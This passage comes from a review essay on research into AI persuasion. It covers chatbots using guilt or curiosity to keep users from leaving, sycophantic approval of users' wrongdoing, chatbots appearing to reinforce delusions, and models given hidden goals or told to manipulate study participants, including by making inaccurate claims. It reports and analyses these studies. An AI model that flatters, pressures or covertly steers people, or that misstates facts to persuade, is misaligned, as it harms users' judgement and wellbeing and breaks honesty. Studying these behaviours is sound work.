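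The transcripts suggest that politeness was another motive. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. After Jessie pretended to grab one person's arm, the person offered to talk again "maybe after 8:00 pm EST". The questionnaire didn't measure politeness, so the statistical analysis could not have detected its influence. These people still wanted to leave but delayed it to be polite. They complied without being persuaded, which looks like normative influence from a machine.

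In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the delay didn't depend on attachment. The "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. But 15 minutes is hardly long enough to form a relationship, and the researchers tested only the reply that arouses curiosity. A plea such as "I need you" might work much better from a companion someone has talked to every night for a year, and guilt might then matter after all.

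The tactics also carry different risks for the company. The needy reply and the arm-grabbing made people more inclined to quit, complain publicly and say the company deserved to be sued. The "one more thing" reply had no detectable effect on any of these, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a plain farewell. Since it also holds users longest, it is the tactic a company has least reason to give up. But people were stating their intentions after reading one exchange with a fictional company, and users who heard about "one more thing" every evening might well get tired of it.

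### How often chatbots take the user's side

Flattery can affect what people believe, whereas the replies to a goodbye mostly affected how long they stayed. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Earlier research mostly measured whether models agreed with false factual claims, while Cheng and colleagues studied whether models approve of users' actions.

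The Decoder describes one of the cases, in which someone asked whether it had been wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o said it wasn't wrong and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

The researchers put three kinds of question to 11 models and counted how often each explicitly endorsed the user's action. Human replies to ordinary requests for advice endorsed the action 39% of the time. The researchers describe the models' rate as "48% higher". The labels on their chart imply that this means percentage points, which would put the models' rate at about 87%. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers selected only posts where the forum had blamed the poster, so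 the human rate was zero. The models cleared the poster in 51% of these cases. The third set described harmful acts, including lying and forging a signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

These rates leave out replies that took no explicit position. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice received a reply that took one. The researchers tried other ways of counting and still found that models endorsed actions far more often than people did. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the exact rates are for models that companies have since replaced or updated.

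Judging by the Reddit figures, a chatbot's approval is weak evidence that someone was in the right. The models cleared about half of the posters who were in the wrong. Even if they also cleared every poster who was in the right, "you did nothing wrong" would at most double the odds that a poster was right. Someone who began with even odds should move to about 66%, or less if the models sometimes blame innocent people.

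### What agreement does to users

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Two of them, with 1,604 people, had already appeared in a preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). In the first two experiments, people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had blamed for a conflict, then read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own past in eight rounds of live chat with a model that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

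The table shows the difference between people who got approval and people who got disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7. Willingness to repair combines apologising, doing something to make things better and changing one's own behaviour.

| Experiment | People | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
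| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, and even that comparison may overstate what flattery does. The researchers had instructed the disapproving model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the difference between the models combines two opposing effects, as with the Swiss political questions. The study has no neutral adviser for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. It is also hard to tell who was misled in the live chats, because the conflicts were ambiguous and some of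 the people who became surer that they were right may have been right.

In the live chats, people rated the approving model's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model 8–9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some of the difference must come from how unpleasant the other model was.

People who thought a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought an AI had, but the reply influenced both groups about equally. A friendly tone didn't change people's judgements of the conflict either. But approval had larger effects on people who thought the adviser was more objective. The researchers measured this opinion rather than assigning it, so the causation could run the other way, with people calling an adviser objective because they had found it convincing. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that people mentioned objectivity about equally often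 whether the model approved or disapproved, so they weren't good at noticing flattery.

None of this shows that approval bypasses deliberation, because the two kinds of reply also contained different reasons. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A user could think carefully about everything in such a reply and still reach a lopsided conclusion, much like the writers whose biased assistant supplied arguments for one side. To separate the effect of praise from that of content, researchers could keep the reasons the same and vary only whether the chatbot tells users they did well.

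### How training can reward flattery

Developers partly train chatbots on people's approval. Commonly, people compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that this model rates highly. If people have even a slight preference for replies that take their side, training on many thousands of comparisons gradually makes the chatbot more agreeable, whether or not the developer wants it to flatter users.

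This is almost a pure case of what Klenk calls indifference. Raters can give honest and empty praise the same score, particularly in personal disputes, where they have heard only one side and nobody can look up the answer.

Cheng and colleagues think training has probably already pushed models in this direction. Their experiments show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not that this preference has shaped models through training. To test that, a developer could train two copies of a model, one on ratings given immediately and the other on ratings given a month later, when users know whether the advice helped. The developer could then compare how often each copy takes the user's side. Developers can also correct the problem when they notice it, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o after complaints that it had become too sycophantic.

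Nobody outside the companies knows whether the manipulative farewells arose in the same way. De Freitas and colleagues say the farewells could come from training, developers' instructions or an unplanned side effect. No manipulative farewells were found in Flourish, which shows that a companion app can let people leave without pressuring them to stay.

### Delusions in long conversations

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) reports that many clinicians have seen a minority of chatbot users drift over days or weeks towards delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite strong evidence against them. Some users also sleep badly, use the chatbot compulsively and withdraw from other people. Delusions are a common symptom of psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, and the press calls the phenomenon "AI psychosis". According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026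 review, the term describes chatbot use and psychosis occurring at around the same time and is not an established diagnosis. The review adds that the evidence can't show that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. A chatbot's messages appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. As the title indicates, they attribute the episode itself to substance use.

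*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur who heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. She had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over the previous three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that a romantic interest returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a low fever, a racing heart, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, and her doctors investigated physical causes extensively.

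Because the messages survive, case reports can show that a chatbot agreed with a patient's delusion, but not what would have happened to the patient without the chatbot. They also can't show how common such cases are, because estimating that requires a defined group of patients.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for mentions of AI in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder. They judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 patients, 0.013% of the 215,712. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

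The researchers also classified what the chatbot seemed to have done in the 28 cases of worsened psychosis. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, become the subject of the delusion in six, and seemed to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. One case fitted no category. They found no cases where the patient and the chatbot had built a delusion together, although some psychiatrists propose that this is how the harm happens. Clinical notes are poor evidence on this question, because a doctor may record that a patient uses ChatGPT without reading the conversations.

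Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 who used AI for ordinary purposes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. But a first psychotic episode doesn't mean that someone was mentally well before it. Sixteen of the 28 had already been in a psychiatric hospital, and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication.

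This makes prior vulnerability a serious rival explanation. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less, has grand ideas and talks a great deal, and a chatbot is available all night, so heavy use could be an early symptom. The study can't rule this out, because the researchers placed patients in the main group only if the notes already suggested that a chatbot had made them worse. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) has the same problem. It covers 119 articles and reports that emotional dependence on chatbots correlates with mental health symptoms, but distress may lead people to depend on chatbots, dependence may cause distress, or both.

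Usage data don't settle the matter either. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Bergson and colleagues say that their own estimate "converges" with this figure, but theirs is the share of psychiatric patients whose clinicians blamed a chatbot in notes covering more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all users who showed possible symptoms in a single week, whatever the cause. Some users would show signs of psychosis even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

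The timing of the cases weakly suggests a link to GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released it in May 2024. But more than half of the study period fell after that date, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness of it were growing. Simulations that the researchers cite found that GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, and that the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. These simulations didn't measure how the models' replies affect patients.

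Most proposed explanations combine the user's vulnerability with the chatbot's behaviour. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that vulnerable users who chat intensively encounter both flattery and invented facts. *Characterizing the spiral* (2026) takes a similar view and says little is known about the exact mechanisms.

### Treating a chatbot as a witness

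Morrin, Nicholls, Deeley and Pollak offer a more general theory in *Playing with the dials of belief* (2026). They propose that people treat a chatbot's output as testimony, that is, as a report from someone in a position to know. Testimony changes a belief more when the listener gives it more weight, or "precision". They suggest that a chatbot's settings, such as its memory and how it relates to the user, raise or lower this weight.

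The weight matters for the same reason it did with the five answers about grapefruit juice. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbours are spying on him, and a chatbot agrees with him on five evenings. If he counts its answers as five independent opinions, each as reliable as those were, he ends up 88% sure. If the chatbot would have agreed with whatever he suggested, he should still be at 10%. The chatbot's memory could make the error harder to notice, because a reply on Friday that builds on Monday's conversation may sound like new confirmation.

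On this theory, delusions are the extreme end of a range that begins with small changes in conviction. The paper compares a chatbot's settings to drugs that change how much weight the brain gives to social evidence. It also considers whether states involving dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, make people more susceptible, and discusses how the same settings could be used to support patients' wellbeing, radicalise people or imitate politicians.

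The theory fits both explanations of the clinical cases, since a vulnerable person may give too much weight to testimony that is itself unreliable. This makes it hard to refute with case reports. An experiment could test it more directly by giving healthy volunteers the same chatbot for several weeks, with memory switched on for half of them, and tracking a harmless belief, such as whether a friend is annoyed with them. Researchers could vary the chatbot's warmth separately. So far the evidence on warmth is discouraging for the theory. A friendly tone made no difference to people's judgements in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, though each participant read only one reply.

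## How much AI persuasion depends on arguments and how much on pressure

Besides being warm, a chatbot can frighten people, make them feel guilty or tell them that everyone else agrees. To measure how much these tactics add to its arguments, researchers have to compare a chatbot that uses them with one that argues for the same conclusion without them. Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation is the largest attempt so far.

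### A model told to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, investing and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and marked their view again. The experimenters varied how they learned about it:

- Some chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret goal, such as turning them against a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
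- Others chatted with the same model when it had only a secret goal. Its instructions told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- The rest turned over six cards with short printed arguments or reviews that favoured one side.

Participants could then act on their views. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and give up some of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to support a campaign group. In the investing experiments, they could invest a smaller bonus in the funds they had chosen, and in the health experiments, they could give up part of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, but participants thought real money was at stake.

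The percentages in the table come from the study's own counts. "Firmer view" covers people who started neutral or on the persuader's side and moved at least halfway to the persuader's end of the scale. "Changed sides" covers people who started on the opposite side and crossed the middle.

| Outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model with only a goal | Cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: firmer view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
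| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Investing: firmer view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Investing: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Investing: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Investing: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: firmer view | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
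| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

A second language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of responses from the model given only a goal. Yet the two models did not differ reliably on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three topics, they differed reliably on only three of the 12 outcomes: firmer views about investing and both changes of view about health.

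Akbulut and colleagues reasonably conclude that using more cues doesn't necessarily make manipulation more successful, but this doesn't show that the cues had no effect. The model told to manipulate had the higher rate on all 12 outcomes, though nine of the differences were between 0.1 and 3.5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance individually. The 12 results are also not independent, because each person contributed to three of them. Even so, a small advantage seems more likely than none.

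The three larger differences are hard to attribute to the cues, because nobody counted cues in the investing or health conversations. The paper mentions a ban on invented information only for the model that was given just a goal, so the other model may have persuaded people with made-up facts.

In health, the model given only a goal persuaded poorly, producing fewer firm views than the cards did. People rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with more than 4 for the models in the other two topics. The researchers suspect that Gemini's safeguards on medical topics made it dull and repetitive. The health cards were also unusually effective. The policy cards contained arguments, but the health cards contained reviews from supposed users of the supplements, such as one who claimed to have fallen asleep within 15 minutes. People may have found other customers' experiences more convincing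 than what the chatbot told them.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. The largest, 4.76, is for people's views about investing becoming firmer after they talked to the manipulative model instead of reading cards. This happened to 49% of the people who talked to the model and 17% of those who read cards, so the share was just under three times as large.

### Fear, guilt and blame

Akbulut and colleagues also looked for correlations between particular cues and outcomes in the policy conversations. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned a group of people or raised doubts about sources such as the news media.

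These results don't establish which cues persuade people, because the researchers didn't randomly assign cues to conversations. The model produced its cues during each conversation, probably in response to what people said. If it used guilt when someone was resisting, guilt would be associated with failure even if it helped a little. Someone who starts by complaining about politicians gives the model an opening to malign them, but may already have been inclined to agree, which could make maligning them look more effective than it was. The conversations also differed in topic and country. Outcomes in India differed reliably from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a cue that was more common in one country could appear to cause differences that were due to the country.

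The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested. With eight cues and four outcomes, there could be up to 32, and chance alone would make one or two of those look significant at the 5% level. They have already revised the correlations once, after finding an error in how they filtered the data. The judging model was also right about 95% of the time on clear examples of the cues but only 57% of the time on borderline ones.

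One of the eight cues was pressure to conform, which strongly affected people in Asch's experiments when the group was unanimous. The paper's discussion of the correlations omits this cue. The model may have used it too rarely, since the analysis left out cues with 150 or fewer observations. To measure any single cue's effect, researchers would have to assign it at random, for example by giving two models the same facts and telling only one of them to add that most people already agree.

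### Advice with a hidden purpose

A smaller experiment, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found much larger effects of a hidden goal. Its 233 participants each faced three imaginary decisions, either about purchases or about emotional problems such as a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that didn't exist or responding to a problem by blaming oneself.

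Participants discussed each decision with one of three AI agents. The neutral agent tried to help them. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option. The third agent had a hidden goal and a set of established psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
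| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the first row (35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the hidden goal), but the gap is large either way.

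In these figures, the neutral agent helped people find the best option while the others led them away from it, so the gap combines two opposing effects, as in Cheng's comparison of approving and disapproving chatbots. DeepMind's cards argued for the same side as its models, which is partly why the differences there look smaller. Sabour's participants chose between imaginary purchases, and might have taken more care with their own money.

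The tactics made no detectable difference to people's choices. The experiment had only about 40 people for each agent and type of decision, so it could have missed a difference of ten points, but its result agrees with DeepMind's finding that telling a model how to manipulate adds little to telling it what to achieve. The tactics may even have made the agent's hidden goal easier to notice. In the purchase decisions, 29% of people who met the agent with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those who met the agent with only a hidden goal.

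Neither study shows what the agents with only a hidden goal were doing instead. They could have flattered people without being told to, or described the bad option's advantages and left out its faults. The experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that a selective account can work without emotional pressure.

### Facts as the main lever

Researchers can test which kind of appeal works best by giving a model the same goal and varying its strategy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*. They collected 76,977 responses from British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and in each one the model used a strategy chosen at random from a set of eight.

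Models told simply to be as persuasive as they could moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than with any other strategy. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic conversation, both did worse than the simple instruction, despite their good reputation among campaigners. Tailoring messages to what the model knew about the person added less than half a point.

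The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded people more, with a correlation of .76. That figure is very uncertain (from .05 to .99), partly because the study compared only eight strategies. Across all the models and instructions in the study, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion.

Counting claims also can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of sounding expert. The 1981 experiment on comprehensive exams had the same problem.

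In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted voters' preferences more than video advertisements typically do. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters towards Trump, and pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters towards Harris.

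Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* (2025) summarises both papers as finding that chatbots persuade less by psychological manipulation than by making many factual claims. The election experiments also suggest this, because the AI persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to (Nature Asia, 2025). That knowledge should have weakened a technique that depends on secrecy more than it would weaken an argument.

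### More claims, less accuracy

Most of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as the models became more persuasive. Hackenburg's fact-checking rated 81% of claims accurate overall. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

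Training had a similar effect. The researchers built a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, and at every turn they used it to pick the one with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. This made the open models about 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. The selection was indifferent in Klenk's sense, because replies were chosen without regard to whether they were true.

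The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one condition, the researchers told a large model to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims than under the usual instruction to give facts, but wasn't any more persuasive. David Rand, an author of both papers, told Science News that lies aren't more compelling than truth. More likely, a model asked for more and more evidence keeps making claims after it has run out of good evidence.

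That is reassuring about the power of lies, but listeners may still end up with false beliefs. When the researchers combined the features that worked best, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed to begin with. These conversations contained about 22 claims each, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. According to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, even models instructed to stay truthful can spread more inaccuracies on some subjects than on others, because their knowledge is uneven.

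### Against people who persuade for a living

If persuasion depends mainly on facts, a system that can produce them instantly should persuade better than skilled humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, fundraising canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell the people on the other end whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

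| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The researchers coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, the debaters made about 50% more claims, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

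The AI without limits answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly the same length and pace, it made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters.

This is good evidence that AI's advantage comes from the number of claims it makes, but the figures don't show that more claims always mean more persuasion. The coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, a 54% increase that implies a total of between four and five. They were as persuasive as a restricted AI that made 12. Each human claim was apparently more persuasive on average, perhaps because the debaters chose better claims or responded more closely to what the other person had said.

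### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested canvassers on raising money, which is their real job. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and gave participants a £1 bonus to keep or donate. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than a control group, while those who talked to the AI, which had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, gave 21.3 pence more.

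The AI was instructed to inform people, but their ratings suggest that it did more than that. The ratings differed most on whether it got them to plan how they would give and whether it led them from small commitments to larger ones, which is much like the foot-in-the-door technique. But the AI scored higher on all 14 questions, so these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been persuaded.

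Facts mattered less in a separate study of political action. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers compared eight strategies, including appeals to emotion, anticipated regret and gradually escalating commitments. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but raised the share who signed the least, by 16.2 points. Escalating commitments raised it by 20.6 points, and a mixture of every strategy raised it by 23.7.

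The researchers found no correlation between how well an approach changed opinions and how well it got people to sign. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because all eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts, and a correlation is hard to detect when one quantity hardly varies. The more useful finding is that opinions changed mostly among people who didn't support the cause, while signing increased mostly among people who already did. Someone who agrees with a petition needs a reminder, a plan or a little embarrassment about not having signed, rather than another argument, so pressure has more potential to increase signing than to change opinions.

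Even so, the strategies without issue facts beat the one with them by only about four points on average. Most of the effect came from having the conversation, whichever strategy the model used, and part of it may have come simply from being asked.

### When there is too much to check

If a conversation with the unrestricted AI lasted the typical 14 minutes, 37 claims would average about one every 23 seconds. That is too little time to look up a statistic, especially as the user also had to read the claims and write replies. A critic could reasonably argue that giving people more facts than they can check also bypasses their judgement.

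The results on accuracy support the critic. In the experiments with expert persuaders, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the number of claims might itself have worked as a cue, as it might have in Chaiken's first experiment. The other possible explanations are that each claim persuades a little, or that a long list is more likely to contain the one argument a particular person cares about.

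People can miss a false statistic and still be judging the quality of an argument, because a plausible false figure gives them as good a reason as a true one until someone checks it. To show that people had stopped evaluating arguments, researchers would need to compare 37 strong arguments with 37 obviously weak ones, and none of these studies did. The large study did find that models persuaded people less with some strategies than with others, so people weren't persuaded just by how much the models said.

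How long the effect lasts is another clue, because attitudes formed with little thought tend to fade sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI kept about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%. If the AI had bypassed people's judgement and the humans had not, we would expect the AI to have kept the smaller share. However, the estimates are so uncertain that it may have done so.

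On balance, a flood of claims weakens deliberation but probably doesn't bypass it. People can still consider what they read, but they have to take nearly all of it on trust, so the result depends on how honest the source is and whether they hear from any others. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the studies, the political scientist Lisa Argyle argues that the ideal of letting the better argument win requires people to have reliable information about many positions. A chatbot set up to persuade gives them a great deal of information about only one position.

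Results from the restricted AI can't show whether speed matters, because it gave people both more time and less to read. In a better test, everyone would get the same claims in the same words, but some people could take as long as they liked and others would be encouraged to look things up.

### Persuading anyone of anything

People who worry about superhuman persuasion may mean that AI will persuade better than the best humans, or that it will be able to persuade almost anyone of anything. The first has already happened in short text conversations, where none of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the average for AI. The second claim is much stronger and doesn't follow from the first, because AI could persuade better than any human and still be unable to convince most people of some things.

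There are some reasons to take the stronger claim seriously. Among people who opposed a policy before talking to the AI, 48% supported it afterwards. Further training could also make models much more persuasive. In the 2025 study, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Choosing replies by their predicted effect made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older version. Developers have barely begun to train large models directly for persuasion, and a system that talks to millions of people could learn what works from every conversation.

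But the measured trends don't suggest that AI persuasion will come close to total control. In the 2025 study, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. At that rate, gaining another 30 points would take 19 tenfold increases, so a gain that large would need another source. Adding more factual claims doesn't look promising either. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points. If tripling the number again added another four, the conversation would contain over 100 claims, and few people would read them all. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories that there are firm psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded.

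Most of these experiments also used policies such as transport or taxation, on which many people have mild opinions, and the debaters had picked the policies they thought easiest to argue for. Even if an eight-minute conversation changes someone's view on rail spending, we still know little about whether a longer one could make them leave their religion or betray a friend.

Sceptics think the bigger obstacle is attention. The participants were paid to sit and read, and most people won't spend a quarter of an hour discussing housing policy with a machine designed to change their mind. If a campaign got 5% of voters to have such a conversation, average opinion across the electorate would shift by about 0.6 points that day. If the effect faded as it did in the follow-up, about 0.1 points of that shift would remain some months later. That could matter in a very close election, but it would be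 hard to notice in any other. An opposing campaign could also use the same technology to cancel the effect.

This argument applies more to campaigns than to the companies that run chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so a developer wouldn't have to attract anyone's attention. It could slightly slant the answers in conversations that people started themselves, and do so for years. The follow-up measured how the effect of one conversation fades, but not whether the effects of many conversations accumulate. If repeated conversations only renew a fading effect, the sceptics are mostly right, but if the effects accumulate, even a slight slant could eventually change people's views substantially.

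Short text experiments have other limits. The persuaders were strangers, so nobody risked losing a friendship by disagreeing. People could close a chat window more easily than they could leave a spoken or face-to-face conversation. Donating £1 or giving a signature is a small commitment, and people who agree to chat with strangers online for money may not resemble those who would never do it.

The omissions also bias the comparison between arguments and pressure. A chatbot that someone started using five minutes ago can present its facts in full, but it has little to threaten them with and no affection to withdraw. Ethics committees rightly restrict experiments with stronger pressure, so researchers have compared fully presented facts with only mild pressure. Information was more persuasive than pressure in these experiments, but none of them involved a chatbot that the user was attached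 to.

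## What helps people resist

A protection that works against one kind of influence can be useless against another. Checking the statistics a chatbot cites won't help someone who keeps talking to it because leaving feels rude, and the courage to disagree with a group won't help a witness who honestly misremembers a robbery. Someone who ignored everybody would be very hard to manipulate but would also miss a lot of good advice, so a fair test of a protection has to include honest influence as well as dishonest influence.

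### Facing a group

In both Asch's and Milgram's experiments, the pressure weakened greatly when one or two people refused to go along with it. Deutsch and Gerard's students also resisted the group much better if they wrote down an answer before hearing the others. Answering in private helped too, though it is uncertain how much. Privacy reduces the fear of disapproval but doesn't make the group's answers less convincing. Deciding first gives people a judgement of their own to compare with the group's.

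These line experiments make the protections look better than they are, because researchers counted errors only when the majority was wrong. A student who ignored the others would have had an almost perfect score. On a trivia question that the group knows more about, someone who writes down an answer and sticks to it will do worse than someone who listens to the group. It makes more sense to choose an answer first, then look at what others think and change it only for a reason.

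Whoever runs a fake crowd can remove a dissenter, so people can't rely on hearing one. It helps to check whether the sources are independent. Suppose five people tell a patient the same thing about grapefruit juice. He could ask each of them how they know. If four of them name the first person's post, he should count the five answers as one. But it isn't clear that people will ask, and liars can invent five different sources.

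People can also pick up false details from one other person. In *Protecting against misinformation* (Kękuś, Dziubańska and colleagues, 2024), pairs of people sat at the same screen and saw different versions of a crime without knowing it. They then answered questions that led them to misinform each other. An extended warning before the individual memory test eliminated this influence, while two other methods only reduced it.

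### Warning a witness

*Interrogative Suggestibility Revisited* (Polczyk, Kuczek and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three protections using Gudjonsson's scale, with 180 to 199 people in each experiment. In the first experiment, the interviewer warned about half the participants that some questions might be misleading and told them not to rely on hints in the questions. Some participants got the standard questions, while others got a milder set that left out the most forceful suggestions, such as a choice between two false alternatives.

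| Questions | Warning | Suggestions accepted (of 15) | Answers changed after criticism (of 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | No | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Standard | Yes | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Mild | No | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Mild | Yes | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The warning cut the number of suggestions people accepted by more than a third when the questions were standard, but made no detectable difference when they were mild. Using mild questions protected people about as well as warning them, which is useful to police because they can control their own questions more easily than a witness's state of mind.

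Afterwards the experimenters revealed that they had been testing suggestibility and asked people where each detail had come from. On the standard test, unwarned people had accepted 21% of the suggestions that they now said were not in the story, and warned people 9%. When people mistook a suggestion for a memory of the story, they usually accepted it, and the warning made no reliable difference (79% without it, 69% with it).

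Across the three experiments, people accepted between 10% and 21% of the suggestions that they later said were not in the story. Polczyk and colleagues interpret this as knowingly giving in. But the participants had just learned that the questions were misleading, so some may have spotted the false details only in hindsight.

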